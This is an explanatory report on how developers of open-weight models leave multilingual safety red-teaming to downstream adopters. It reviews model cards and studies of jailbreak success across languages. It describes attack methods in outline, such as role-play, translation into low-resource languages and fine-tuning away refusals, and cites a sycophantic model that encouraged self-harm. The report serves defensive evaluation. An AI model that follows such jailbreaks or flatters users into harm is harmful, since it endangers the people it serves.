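# Leaving the Red-Teaming of Open-Weight AI Models to Downstream Communities

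## What is handed over when a model's weights are released

Developers of open-weight AI models, which anyone can download, run and modify, often test them for safety in a few languages and uses and leave the rest of the testing to whoever adopts them. For example, Microsoft lists 23 supported languages for *Phi-4-mini-instruct*, a small language model it released in February 2025, but its red team, the people who attack a model to find its faults, worked in eight of them. In the model's documentation, Microsoft acknowledges that the Phi-4 family has the difficulties common to multilingual releases, and says that developers who adopt the model "will be better positioned to test for performance or safety gaps" in the languages and cultures they serve.

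In this handover, the upstream developer (the organisation that trains and releases the model) delegates some of the safety testing to downstream developers (anyone who adapts the model or builds a product on it). Microsoft does this openly, while others do it implicitly by not saying what they left untested. Advice like Microsoft's is widespread. *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (2024), a study of open models' documentation, found that the most common recommendation to downstream developers was to assess the risks of their own use case. This recommendation made up about 30% of the risk advice addressed to them. Much of the risk advice was too generic to act on.

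### Weights, training and tests

A model's weights are the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. Phi-4-mini has 3.8 billion of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence, lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machine. Users of a closed model such as Anthropic's Claude 4 have to send their requests to a service someone else controls. Most developers of open-weight models withhold the training data and code, and some attach restrictive licences, though people often call these models "open source". Phi-4-mini is released under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions.

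Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller set of examples to adapt its weights to a particular job, such as handling a minority language or writing up medical notes. Safety training is largely fine-tuning in which the developer adjusts the weights until the model refuses harmful requests or handles them safely. For Phi-4-mini, Microsoft used supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate sample answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns which of two answers to favour. Both methods change the same weights that any later fine-tuning will change, so a downstream developer can undo safety training, sometimes without meaning to.

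Developers check the result with benchmarks and red-teaming. A safety benchmark gives every model the same fixed list of prompts, so scores are comparable, but dangers that nobody thought to put on the list go untested. Red-teamers, whether people or programs, try to draw harmful output from the model and adapt their approach to its responses. Microsoft used both methods on Phi-4-mini. Its red team found that the model resisted jailbreaks (tricks for getting round refusals) across languages, but that attack prompts written for a particular language and drawing on its culture could still produce harmful content. A benchmark translated from English would probably not have contained those prompts, which is a good reason to include speakers of the language among the testers.

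Microsoft reports all this in a model card, a developer's published account of a model's training, intended uses, tests and limits. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) covers two open-weight models. OpenAI says it did not write a "system card" because other people would build and maintain the systems in which these models run. It also warns that some of those people will need extra safeguards to match the protections in its own products.

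One such safeguard is a guard model, a separate model that screens what goes into or comes out of the main one. A homework helper for schools might use a guard model to check every answer before a pupil sees it. Microsoft advises developers who build on Phi-4-mini to use a safety classifier that suits their application, either an available one or a custom one.

All of these tools need text to learn from, and some languages have little. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) gives Swahili and Burmese as examples of low-resource languages, in which data is scarce and often of poor quality and unrepresentative of their speakers. A low-resource language can still have many speakers, as Swahili does, with many millions. The shortage affects testing as well as training, since people have to write the test prompts and judge the answers. In its card, Microsoft calls for the whole industry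 to invest in safety datasets for such languages.

### Who can do what along the chain

Suppose a charity in Tanzania downloads Phi-4-mini, fine-tunes it on health leaflets in Swahili (which is not one of the 23 languages the model supports) and offers it to patients as a phone app. Microsoft is the upstream developer, the charity is the downstream developer and the patients are the users. The three have very different powers over the model.

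| Who | Sees the original training data | Can change the weights | Can watch use | Can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Only in copies it holds or publishes | Only on services it runs | Can stop offering the download, cannot delete other people's copies |
| The charity | No | Yes | Yes, in its own app | Yes, its own app |
| A patient using the app | No | No | No | No, can only stop using it |
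| Someone running the raw model at home | No | Yes | Only their own use | Only their own copy |

The charity's biggest handicap is the lack of detail about the training data. Microsoft describes the data in general terms, as five trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process), primarily English, drawn from filtered public documents and synthetic text. The charity cannot look up how much Swahili the model saw, or whether the safety training included any, so it has to learn what the model can do in Swahili mostly by testing it. This is normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition asks for.

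On the other hand, the charity can read its app's logs (if it keeps any), put a guard model between the patients and the app's model, and take the app offline the same afternoon something goes wrong. Microsoft can do none of this for the charity's copy. If a downstream developer exists and has the money and skill to test, delegation at least gives the testing to the party that can act on the results.

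Sometimes there is no such developer. The Phi-4-mini download page includes ready-made commands for starting the model, one of them a single line. Someone who runs that line gets the raw model, with no guard model and nobody reading the logs. Microsoft addresses its advice to developers, but here only the user is left to follow it. That user may never have opened the model card and has no particular reason to know that the model's safety in their language is an open question.

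Real chains are also often longer than the charity's. One person fine-tunes a model, another compresses the result to fit a laptop, and a third builds an app on the compressed version. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out that such chains often cross jurisdictions, that any participant can introduce harmful behaviour, and that it becomes hard to say who is accountable. Many participants are individuals. According to Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main model-sharing site, independent or unaffiliated developers accounted for 17% of downloads before 2022 and 39% in 2025. The "downstream developer" in a model card may therefore be one person working in the evenings without a safety team.

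### How widely people use these models

There is no full count of copies because those on private machines go unreported. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million public models, and over 170,000 of them derive from Alibaba's Qwen family, according to the company's autumn 2026 figures, reported by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) in *Hugging Face最新报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026). Alibaba itself counts more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives. It also claims more than 3 billion downloads in six months, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, but downloads are a poor guide to the number of users because one automated system can fetch the same file many times.

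Companies that route requests to many models can measure how much of their traffic goes to open-weight models, though the figures vary with their customers. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise : Databricks révèle l'essor des modèles ouverts et du multi-fournisseur* (2026) reports that, on Databricks' gateway, the open-weight share of tokens sent to models that Databricks hosts rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in early November. Kitson's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time* (2026) reports an open-weight share of 56% on Vercel's gateway in August. In Mozilla's developer survey, 79% of respondents use open models and 71% use closed ones, although open models reach production less often. According to Hugging Face's figures, the leading open models match the best closed models' scores two to five months later. Delegated testing therefore concerns much of everyday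 AI use and models that are not far behind the best.

### What release does to testing

When OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version was excessively sycophantic and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version, which ended the problem for everyone who used the service. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If someone finds a comparable fault in that model, OpenAI can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone switch to it. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but copies that people have already saved or posted elsewhere keep working.

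When a tester finds a fault in a closed model after release, the provider can still protect every user, but with open weights the same finding protects only the people who hear of it and act. Testing before release therefore matters more for an open-weight model than for a closed one. Delegation nevertheless moves part of the testing to after release, a problem that the wording of a model card cannot fix.

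Second, downstream developers may not be running the model that the upstream developer tested. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which both benign and hostile fine-tuning drew harmful behaviour from models that were relatively safe as released. Microsoft's test results apply to the weights it published, so after the charity has fine-tuned those weights on Swahili leaflets, it cannot assume that the results still hold, even in English.

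Researchers are working on safeguards that survive fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that removing harmful material before training resists hostile fine-tuning ten times more effectively than defences added afterwards. This filtering seems to work for technical knowledge, such as weapons-related biology, but Casper and colleagues conclude from current studies that it does not make safeguards durable for simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or refusing harmful requests. Much of a safety test in a new language examines those tendencies, so for now the downstream developer has to retest them after each change.

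The upstream developer also can no longer see how people use the model. If the provider of a closed model notices a growing number of medical questions in Amharic, it knows what to test next. Microsoft gets no such information from downloaded copies and depends on people volunteering feedback, which its model card invites.

Release does help testers by letting anyone examine the model on their own hardware without asking the developer's permission. This widens the pool of people who might find a flaw, though it doesn't guarantee that they will. Any upstream developer is also limited in what it can test. Hall, in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, quotes Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, who says that safety "increasingly depends on the whole system around a model". Microsoft could have tested Phi-4-mini in Swahili before release, but not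 the charity's app, which did not exist yet.

### Accidental harm and deliberate misuse

Some harm from a model is accidental. People use it in good faith, and its output hurts them or someone else, as when a patient asks the charity's app about a medicine and gets the wrong dose. Deliberate misuse starts with a person who wants the harmful output, such as a fraudster who asks for a convincing letter from a bank. Microsoft's card separates the two, listing unreliable health and legal advice under high-risk scenarios, and fraud, spam and malware under misuse. Someone in a crisis who asks about self-harm should be grouped with the patient, because they are the one who gets hurt, even though asking for something dangerous may look like misuse.

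The distinction matters because safeguards work differently in the two cases. The patient doesn't want to bypass the guard model and the charity wants it to work, so testing it in Swahili and fixing the problems found can directly reduce the number of wrong doses. But a determined fraudster can skip the charity's app, download the weights and remove the safeguards, and nothing the charity tests or fixes affects that copy. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models exist in versions fine-tuned to disable their safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

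So delegation makes much more sense for accidental harm than for misuse by people with their own copy. The best time to test for such misuse is before release, while the upstream developer can still withhold the weights. OpenAI did some of this testing on gpt-oss-120b, fine-tuning it as an attacker might for harmful biological, chemical and cyber tasks to see how capable it would become. On most of the biological evaluations, at least one existing open model came close to the fine-tuned version without any such tuning, and OpenAI concluded that release would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

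Red-teaming can uncover either sort of harm, and developers often report the results together. Microsoft's red team, for example, examined hate speech and bias, violent crimes, specialised advice and election information. A failure on violent crimes would mostly help someone who already meant harm, while bad specialised advice would mostly hurt the person who trusted it.

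## Reading a model card for what was tested

To find out how much testing is left, a downstream developer has to start from the model card. Few upstream developers list what they skipped, so the reader has to infer the gaps from what they report testing. The usual obstacle is that cards give several language counts that mean different things. Training languages are those in the text the model learned from, supported languages are those the upstream developer says the model should work in, and tested languages are those in which the upstream developer reports having tested safety. Someone who reads that a model learned from 200 languages can easily assume that its developer tested safety in all 200, when the developer may have tested eight, or one.

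These steps keep the counts apart:

1. Write down the training languages, or just their number if the developer does not list them.
2. Write down the supported languages.
3. Find the languages in which the developer tested safety. Scores for mathematics, translation or general knowledge do not count.
4. Write down the types of harm that the testers looked for, such as hate speech or bad medical advice.
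5. Write down the method: who or what wrote the attacks, whether the testers sent single messages or held conversations, and which version of the model they attacked.
6. List the languages and uses of the planned product and cross off those that the developer's tests cover. The downstream developer has to test the remainder.

The tests listed in a model card are easiest to record in a grid, with a row for each language and a column for each type of harm. A test for hate speech in Thai fills one square but leaves the squares for medical advice in Thai and hate speech in Turkish empty.

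The Tanzanian charity that wants to use Phi-4-mini in a health app can do this exercise in a few minutes. Microsoft does not list Swahili among the supported languages or the red-teamed ones, so the charity's whole Swahili row is empty. Microsoft's red team did examine specialised advice, probably the harm that matters most to patients, but only in other languages.

### Four forms of delegation

Upstream developers leave the tests they haven't run to others by saying nothing about them, giving a general warning, declaring a use out of scope, or explicitly transferring responsibility. One model card can combine several of these approaches.

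A model card is hardest to interpret when it omits what was tested. If a developer publishes safety scores without naming a language, the reader cannot tell whether its tests covered English alone or twenty languages. The cautious assumption is that the developer did not test any language it does not name.

From a general warning, readers learn that gaps exist but not where they are. Microsoft's remark that adopters are better placed to test their own languages is one such warning. It is true of practically every model, so it cannot help the charity choose between two of them.

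A developer that declares a use out of scope tells readers what it doesn't support, but readers tend to infer that every other use has passed a safety test. That doesn't follow. A developer may support a language because the model writes it fluently, without having tested the model's safety in that language.

In an explicit transfer, the developer states that whoever uses the model in a certain way is responsible for doing so safely. This makes clear who the developer expects to do the testing. But the adopter gets no test data or money with the responsibility, and may be no better able to test the model than before.

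### Phi: from one language to eight

Microsoft's Phi models are good for practicing how to read a model card because the company has described three rounds of red-teaming, the first in one language, the second in four, and the third in eight. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) covers the first two rounds.

The red team tested the original Phi-3 models, released in April 2024, only in English because Microsoft had not trained them on curated multilingual data. The testers posed both as ordinary users who ask for harmful content directly and as more skilled attackers who disguise requests with simple codes or use known jailbreaks. In both roles, they used single messages and longer conversations to test for harms that included phishing, hate speech, sexual content and violence. After several cycles of attack and retraining, the models produced on average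 75% less harmful content in response to the red team's prompts. Because those prompts were in English, this figure belongs only in the English row of the grid.

Phi-3.5 followed in August 2024 with multilingual abilities, and the red team recruited fluent speakers to test one of the new models, Phi-3.5-MoE, in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch as well as English. They translated one set of prompts by hand and tested the model with it in all four languages. They also combined well-known jailbreaks with requests that the model normally refuses, and tried role-playing over several turns, with some scenarios specific to Dutch or Chinese culture. The tests covered violent content, sexual content, hate speech and a category labelled only "ECI", which probably stands for election-critical information.

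The model behaved similarly in all four languages. It usually refused direct requests and resisted the common jailbreaks. It refused slightly more often in English, and it often refused in English when the harmful request was in another language. With role-playing, the testers got it to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language. The culturally specific scenarios also elicited harmful content, but the model produced much the same content when the testers prompted it in English.

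This is reassuring for Spanish and Dutch, but it covers only three languages besides English, all with plenty of training text. Haider and colleagues warn that they did not test medium- and low-resource languages extensively, and that safety training in English may transfer less well to them. They also give no rates for the manual tests. They report this exercise only for Phi-3.5-MoE, not for Phi-3.5-mini, which is smaller and more likely to be used in a phone app.

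The automated tests gave somewhat mixed results across languages. In one, an AI attacker tried to get the models to continue harmful text in seven languages other than English. The harmful-response rate stayed below 2% in each, compared with 0.4% in English for Phi-3.5-MoE and 0.6% for Phi-3.5-mini. In another, with about 2,800 malicious prompts per language, Phi-3.5-MoE refused 88% in Spanish but only 66% in Chinese, although the red team had found similar behaviour in the two languages.

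These results do not strictly conflict, because the automated judge, GPT-4, checked only for refusals, and an answer can be harmless without being a refusal. A competing model, Mistral-Nemo, also refused less often in Chinese (71%) than in Spanish (85%), so the prompts or the judge may explain part of the difference. Still, a reader who noted only "similar in four languages" would miss a good reason to examine Chinese more closely, and might also miss that Microsoft ran its automated jailbreak test only in English.

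For Phi-4-mini, Microsoft's red team worked in English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish, Portuguese, Arabic, Thai and Russian. Subtracting those eight from the 23 supported languages leaves 15:

- Czech, Danish, Dutch, Finnish and French
- German, Hebrew, Hungarian, Italian and Korean
- Norwegian, Polish, Swedish, Turkish and Ukrainian

Microsoft also ran multilingual safety benchmarks on the Phi-4 models, but the card does not name the languages they covered, so some of these 15 may have had an automated test. The card shows only that Microsoft reports no red-teaming in them. The Phi-3.5 results for Dutch are only a hint about where to look in Phi-4-mini, because the newer model has a new architecture, a larger vocabulary and different post-training.

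The red team tested Phi-3 and Phi-3.5 for sexual content but did not include it among the four harm types for Phi-4-mini. Self-harm is not listed for any of the three models, though the testers may have counted it under another harm type.

Suppose an adopter plans to use all 23 languages and cares about those four harm types plus sexual content and self-harm. The grid then has 23 × 6 = 138 squares. If the red team tried each of its four harm types in each of its eight languages, it covered 32 squares, or 23%. Counting languages alone would put coverage at 35%.

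Even when a model card lists a test, it may include few details about it. In this card, Microsoft doesn't give the number of prompts or testers, or the rate of harmful responses in any language. Microsoft does say that longer conversations may make the model easier to jailbreak, in English and other languages, so an adopter who tests only single messages will probably overestimate the model's safety.

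Microsoft's general warning hardly changed as its testing expanded to more languages. Haider and colleagues wrote that adopters were "better positioned" to test when describing the Phi-3 series, which began with models tested only in English. The company later used the same sentence for a model tested in eight languages, so a reader who relied on the warning would not have noticed the improvement.

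### Llama 4: out of scope but permitted

The first two steps are quick with Meta's card for Llama 4, which is available on NVIDIA's *llama-4-scout-17b-16e-instruct* page. Pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from raw text, included 200 languages. Meta supports 12 of them: Arabic, English, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese.

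Meta declares use in any other language out of scope, but a footnote allows developers to fine-tune Llama 4 for more languages if they comply with its licence and acceptable use policy (a list of forbidden uses). As many as 188 languages are therefore both out of scope and permitted, and the footnote makes developers responsible for using the model in them "in a safe and responsible manner". Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* for developers gives the same permission.

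The permission is for fine-tuning. It is less clear whether it also covers prompting the model in Swahili, which is much easier than fine-tuning and probably more common.

The third step yields no safety scores, because Meta publishes none in the card. The card mentions multilingual benchmarks and a red team that included specialists in the content problems of particular countries, but it does not name the languages or the countries. An adopter working in Hindi or Tagalog, two of the 12 supported languages, therefore has no more published safety evidence than one working in Swahili, which is not supported. The list of supported languages is easy to mistake for a list of tested ones. Meta's advice to test before deployment covers every application, including those in supported languages.

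According to a parallel footnote on images, Meta has tested Llama 4's understanding of up to five input images, and developers who use more are responsible for reducing the risks and should do "additional testing and tuning". This clause is better than the one about languages because it includes both a tested limit and instructions for developers who exceed it. To match it, Meta would have to write that it had tested safety in certain languages and that adopters should test the others. The image clause still has a weakness, because a model can understand five images correctly and respond to them harmfully.

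For common uses such as chatbots, Meta tested the Llama 4 models together with a guard model, Llama Guard 3, so those tests don't cover the models running without it. Meta also ran all its reported evaluations on 16-bit weights, though it supplies code that compresses Llama 4 Scout to 4 bits to fit on a single chip. Anyone adopting the compressed version would have to check whether compression affects safety.

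### gpt-oss: silence among the numbers

Readers cannot tell from OpenAI's card for the gpt-oss models which languages its safety tests covered. OpenAI measured general knowledge in 14 languages, where the larger model averaged 81.3% at its highest reasoning setting, but this shows only that the model can answer exam questions in those languages. The tables on disallowed content and jailbreaks cover harms from hate speech to self-harm instructions but do not list any languages. OpenAI built one set of test conversations to resemble real use of its products, so that set may well include several languages.

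The same tables show why checking the test method is a separate step. On an older set of requests for help with non-violent wrongdoing, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe output almost every time. On a newer set with longer and less straightforward conversations, it did so only 69% of the time for the same type of harm. OpenAI says that its recent models score too well on the older test for it to be informative. An adopter who checked off "illicit advice" based on the older test would miss a failure rate of about three in ten on the newer one.

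OpenAI is much more specific about some risks of building on the model. It reports that the gpt-oss models are worse than its closed model o4-mini at following a developer's standing instructions when a user tries to override them, so developers may be less able to block jailbreaks with those instructions. It adds that developers can fine-tune the models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter. It also tells developers not to show users the model's written reasoning without filtering it, because OpenAI deliberately did not train that reasoning to be safe. These warnings tell developers about specific weaknesses and how to address them. The statement on OpenAI's summary page that other stakeholders will make their own decisions about keeping their systems safe is much less useful to them.

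### Apertus: more than a thousand languages

Apertus is a family of models from Swiss public research institutions, which publish the training data and code as well as the weights. It was trained on far more languages than the other models here. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on the first version, reports 1,811.

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes version 1.5 and covers security and safety in section 5.9. The team used three benchmarks for bias and toxicity in English and a fourth, PolyGloToxicityPrompts, for toxicity in other languages. The section gives one toxicity score per model for that fourth benchmark, without breaking it down by language or listing the languages, so an adopter cannot fill in a row for Romansh or Swahili.

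The team also reviewed every release candidate by hand and could block a release based on the results. The reviewers concentrated on severe harms, including help with weapons and child sexual abuse, but also covered harmful health advice and disinformation. They tested versions with the refusals removed, because anyone can remove them from an open-weight model, and gave outside evaluators access to those versions. The team does not publish the detailed criteria, because they could help an attacker, but will supply the review report on request. The charity should ask for the report, because it covers health advice and may contain useful information that is missing from the public scores.

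Much of the data Xu and colleagues used to teach their model to follow instructions and reason is concentrated in a few dozen languages. They acknowledge that they did not evaluate quality in the "long tail" of training languages, which probably contains more than 1,700 languages. This concerns quality rather than safety, but a team that has not checked the quality of a model's answers in a language is unlikely to have checked their safety.

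Manual testing has already found that Apertus 1.5 sometimes identifies another company as its developer, particularly in lower-resource languages. Users of the first version reported that long conversations broke down, especially when they switched languages, which the benchmarks had not measured. Neither fault is very dangerous, but both suggest that a good average score can hide problems in the languages an adopter might care about.

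Xu and colleagues conclude that the main defence against malicious misuse is the models' limited capability rather than their safety training. The smaller model complied with 1.3% of direct harmful requests but 31.5% of human-written jailbreaks. An adopter who needs resistance to jailbreaks should therefore plan to use a guard model from the start.

The results for the four families look like this:

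| Model | Languages the developer mentions | Languages named in safety tests | How the developer leaves the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 23 supported | 8, by red-teaming | General warning |
| Llama 4 | 200 in pre-training, 12 supported | None | Out of scope, with responsibility transferred |
| gpt-oss | 14 in a general-knowledge test | None | Silence on languages, specific advice on some risks |
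| Apertus 1.5 | 1,811 in the first version's training | English, plus others it does not name | Says that it did not evaluate quality in the long tail |

Only Microsoft publishes enough information to calculate the gap, which is 15 languages for Phi-4-mini. The other developers may have larger gaps that outsiders can't count, so this figure doesn't show that Phi-4-mini is the least tested of the four.

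### What a survey of 500 cards can and cannot show

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the documentation of the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. It found a model card of some kind for 99.6% of them and safety-specific fields for 75.2%. It also counted safety-related keywords in each card as a measure of the card's depth.

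Across several types of regression, the number of downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in keyword counts, so an adopter cannot assume that a widely used model has thorough documentation. The developer mattered more. Cards from Meta and Google tended to contain many of the keywords, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models tended to contain few. DeepSeek, Mistral and gpt-oss models appeared among both the sparsely and the extensively documented models. The Qwen result affects a lot of people because many other models derive from that family. Alibaba has a usage policy for Qwen, but its model cards do not refer to it.

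The keyword counts may include irrelevant model cards, because many of the keywords are very general. "Capabilities" counts towards both information security and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. "Environment" counts towards environmental impact, and "synthetic" towards obscene and abusive content. In the Phi-4-mini card, Microsoft recommends the model for "constrained environments", mentions gains in "key capabilities" and says it trained on "synthetic data". Those phrases would match keywords in all four categories, though none of them concerns safety. Some of the 256 models that Chae and colleagues count under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers may likewise have cards that only advertise what the model can do.

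A relevant keyword does not show that anyone ran a test. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often consist of broad disclaimers and omit the test procedure, the failures observed and the conditions under which safety gets worse. A keyword search can also miss tests, since a developer may describe them in detail in a technical report and leave the card short. The 75.2% therefore roughly indicates how many cards mention safety, but not how many of the models were tested for it, let alone in more than one language.

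As a remedy, Chae and colleagues propose a standard safety card. The developer would state whether it had red-teamed the model, who took part and which methods they used. The card would also cover how the model behaved under direct requests, role-playing and gradual escalation, and what the developer had not evaluated. One tick-box reads "Cross-lingual safety behavior not systematically tested". If developers used this card, they would disclose many gaps that they now leave unmentioned, which would help anyone following the steps above. But the template has no separate field for the languages in which the developer did test, so a developer could tick the box and the charity still wouldn't know whether the model had been tested in Swahili. The card needs a line for the tested languages next to the intended uses.

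## How far safety training carries over to untested languages

If a model card reports good safety results only in English, downstream developers should expect worse results in most low-resource languages, but they can't tell from the card how much worse. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models on the same harmful requests in ten languages. The four open-weight models gave harmful answers to 2% to 13.5% of the requests in English and 15.5% to 54% in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu. The two closed models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, stayed at 8% or below in every language, so a large gap is common but not inevitable.

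### Why a model can follow a request it has not learned to refuse

A model learns most of its languages in pre-training, from whatever text the developer has collected. Safety training comes later and uses far fewer examples, mostly in English and a few other high-resource languages (those with plenty of text). A model can therefore learn enough Hausa to follow a harmful request without learning to refuse it in Hausa. Some of the English safety training carries over to other languages, but less of it carries over to those the model knows poorly.

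*The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training helped Llama 2, a small open-weight model from Meta, much more in high-resource languages than in low-resource ones. The team machine-translated a set of harmful prompts and tested them in five high-resource languages, including English, and five low-resource ones: Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu. Before any safety training, 77% of the model's relevant answers were harmful in the high-resource languages and 80% in the low-resource ones. In the chat version, which Meta had trained for safety, the rates were 36% and 57%, so the gap grew from 3 percentage points to 21.

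Shen and colleagues also tried translating the safety training, fine-tuning the original model on safety examples in all ten languages. The harmful-response rate fell to 57% in the high-resource languages but only to 71% in the low-resource ones. A second method, reinforcement learning, did worse. It trains the main model using scores that a reward model gives to its answers. In the low-resource languages, the reward model scored the better of two answers higher only 49% of the time, no better than chance.

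Shen and colleagues attribute the gap to a shortage of text in low-resource languages in pre-training. This is plausible, but their direct test is not very convincing. They repeated the fine-tuning on a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training, and the harmful-response rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap did not change. Poor machine translation may also have spoiled some of the training examples, especially in languages like Kamba.

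Most researchers nevertheless agree about pre-training, according to *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 50 studies. It adds that models tend to split words into more fragments in under-represented scripts and in languages with complex word forms, which makes them worse at interpreting meaning. More encouragingly, one of the reviewed studies found that refusals have a similar internal structure across languages. If so, a developer may be able to strengthen the link between a language and the refusals a model has already learned, instead of training it to refuse from scratch.

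According to the review, even fine-tuning on harmless text can weaken a model's refusals when it teaches the model a new language. Fine-tuning on the Tanzanian charity's leaflets could therefore improve the model's Swahili while making it less safe.

### How weak ability can hide the gap

A model that barely understands a language can look safe in that language. When asked for something dangerous in Kamba, it may repeat the question or produce nonsense. Such an answer is a deflection, meaning it is harmless only because the model misunderstood the prompt or went off topic.

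Shen and colleagues leave deflections out of their harmful-response rate, which makes the chat version of Llama 2 look more dangerous in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. Counting deflections as safe reverses that result. The model gave relevant answers to 91% of the harmful prompts in the high-resource languages but only 37% in the low-resource ones. Multiplying these shares by the average harmful-response rates suggests that it answered roughly 32% of all the prompts harmfully in the high-resource languages and 21% in the low-resource ones.

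Deflections don't offer lasting protection, though. If a later version understood the low-resource languages as well as the high-resource ones but was no more likely to refuse, it would answer about 52% of all the prompts harmfully, up from 21%. A downstream developer who finds a low rate of harmful answers in Hausa should check whether the model is refusing or just failing to understand the prompts, and test again after any update that improves its Hausa.

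### What recent tests found

According to Lemofouet and colleagues, Yong, Menghini and Bach got GPT-4 to answer 79% of a set of harmful prompts in 2023 by trying translations into several low-resource languages. With high-resource languages, the figure was under 15%. More recent tests cover open-weight models and compare individual languages.

Atil and colleagues used 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and 520 from AdvBench. GPT-4o judged the answers, and native speakers checked samples in every language except Swahili, for which the team had not yet found a speaker. For seven of the ten languages, the table gives the percentage of HarmBench requests that drew a harmful answer without a jailbreak.

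| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Turkish | Bengali | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 | 15 | 42.5 | 46.5 | 54 | 45 | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.5 | 12.5 | 24 | 28 | 38 | 33 | 49.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11.5 | 12 | 20 | 26.5 | 44.5 | 17 | 47.5 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 39.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5.5 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1.5 | 6 | 2.5 |

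With 200 requests per language, a difference of a few percentage points may be due to chance, but the difference between 6% and 54% is not. The four open-weight models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

The gap also affects languages with a fair amount of text. Llama 3.1 8B answered over 40% of the requests harmfully in Korean and Turkish. Microsoft supports both languages in Phi-4-mini without reporting any red-teaming in them. Phi-4-mini may behave differently from Llama, but Llama's results are a good reason to red-team languages that aren't low-resource too.

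In the Swahili column, weak language ability may be hiding a safety gap, because Atil and colleagues don't count garbled answers as unsafe. The larger Qwen model was much safer than the smaller one in English but gave more than twice as many harmful answers in Swahili, perhaps because the smaller model often failed to understand the request. This explanation is tentative, since the two models were closer on AdvBench, at 36% for the smaller and 45% for the larger.

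Jailbreaks changed how the languages ranked on safety. Telugu was among the least safe when the testers asked directly but the safest overall under both jailbreaks they tried. Atil and colleagues suggest that a model has to know a language well to follow a complicated jailbreak in it. Lemofouet and colleagues cite the study as showing that low-resource languages remain more vulnerable to jailbreaks, but its results support greater vulnerability only for direct requests.

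*Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful evidence for Malay and Tamil. It introduces SGToxicGuard, a test for the languages of Singapore, including Singlish, an English-based creole. The test starts from 2,563 hateful statements in English, 2,314 in Singlish, 2,144 in Chinese, 1,581 in Malay and 1,871 in Tamil. In one task, the model had to reply to the statement as if in a conversation. In another, it had to rewrite the statement as an engaging tweet with the same meaning. GPT-4o mini then classified each result as hateful or not.

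In conversation, the models did fairly well. With six models and five languages there were 30 combinations, and in 25 of them the rate of hateful replies was below 4%. The worst was 15%, for a model called SeaLLM in Tamil. Writing tweets gave very different results, shown here as the percentage of tweets that were hateful:

| Model | English | Singlish | Chinese | Malay | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
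| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.1 | 36 | 5 | 9 | 36 |
| Mistral 7B | 12 | 57 | 53 | 50 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 54 | 75 | 70 | 57 |
| SeaLLM v3 7B | 9 | 60 | 43 | 39 | 36 |
| SEA-LION v2 | 10 | 18 | 23 | 28 | 34 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2 | 32 | 15 | 16 | 45 |

Qwen gave no hateful replies in Tamil conversation, but when asked to write hateful tweets in Tamil, it did so more than a third of the time. The tweet task is closer to deliberate misuse, while the conversation task is closer to what a customer-service bot might face. A developer who tested only conversation would conclude that Qwen's safety training had carried over to Tamil, and would be badly wrong if they were building a writing assistant.

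Hu and colleagues conclude that low-resource languages are strongly linked to hateful output. Their results support this for some models, but Llama did worst in Chinese, which has far more text than Malay or Tamil. The Singlish results show that similarity to English isn't enough for safety training to carry over either. Developers tuned both SeaLLM and SEA-LION for Southeast Asian languages, but both still wrote hateful tweets much more often in those languages than in English.

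In a third task, the models had to fill the blank in a hateful statement with one of 15 vulnerable groups or a neutral option. Mistral chose a group 18% of the time in English and at least 93% of the time in each of the other languages. This task was much smaller, with 121 statements in Malay and 147 in Tamil, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

### When the scores are nearly equal

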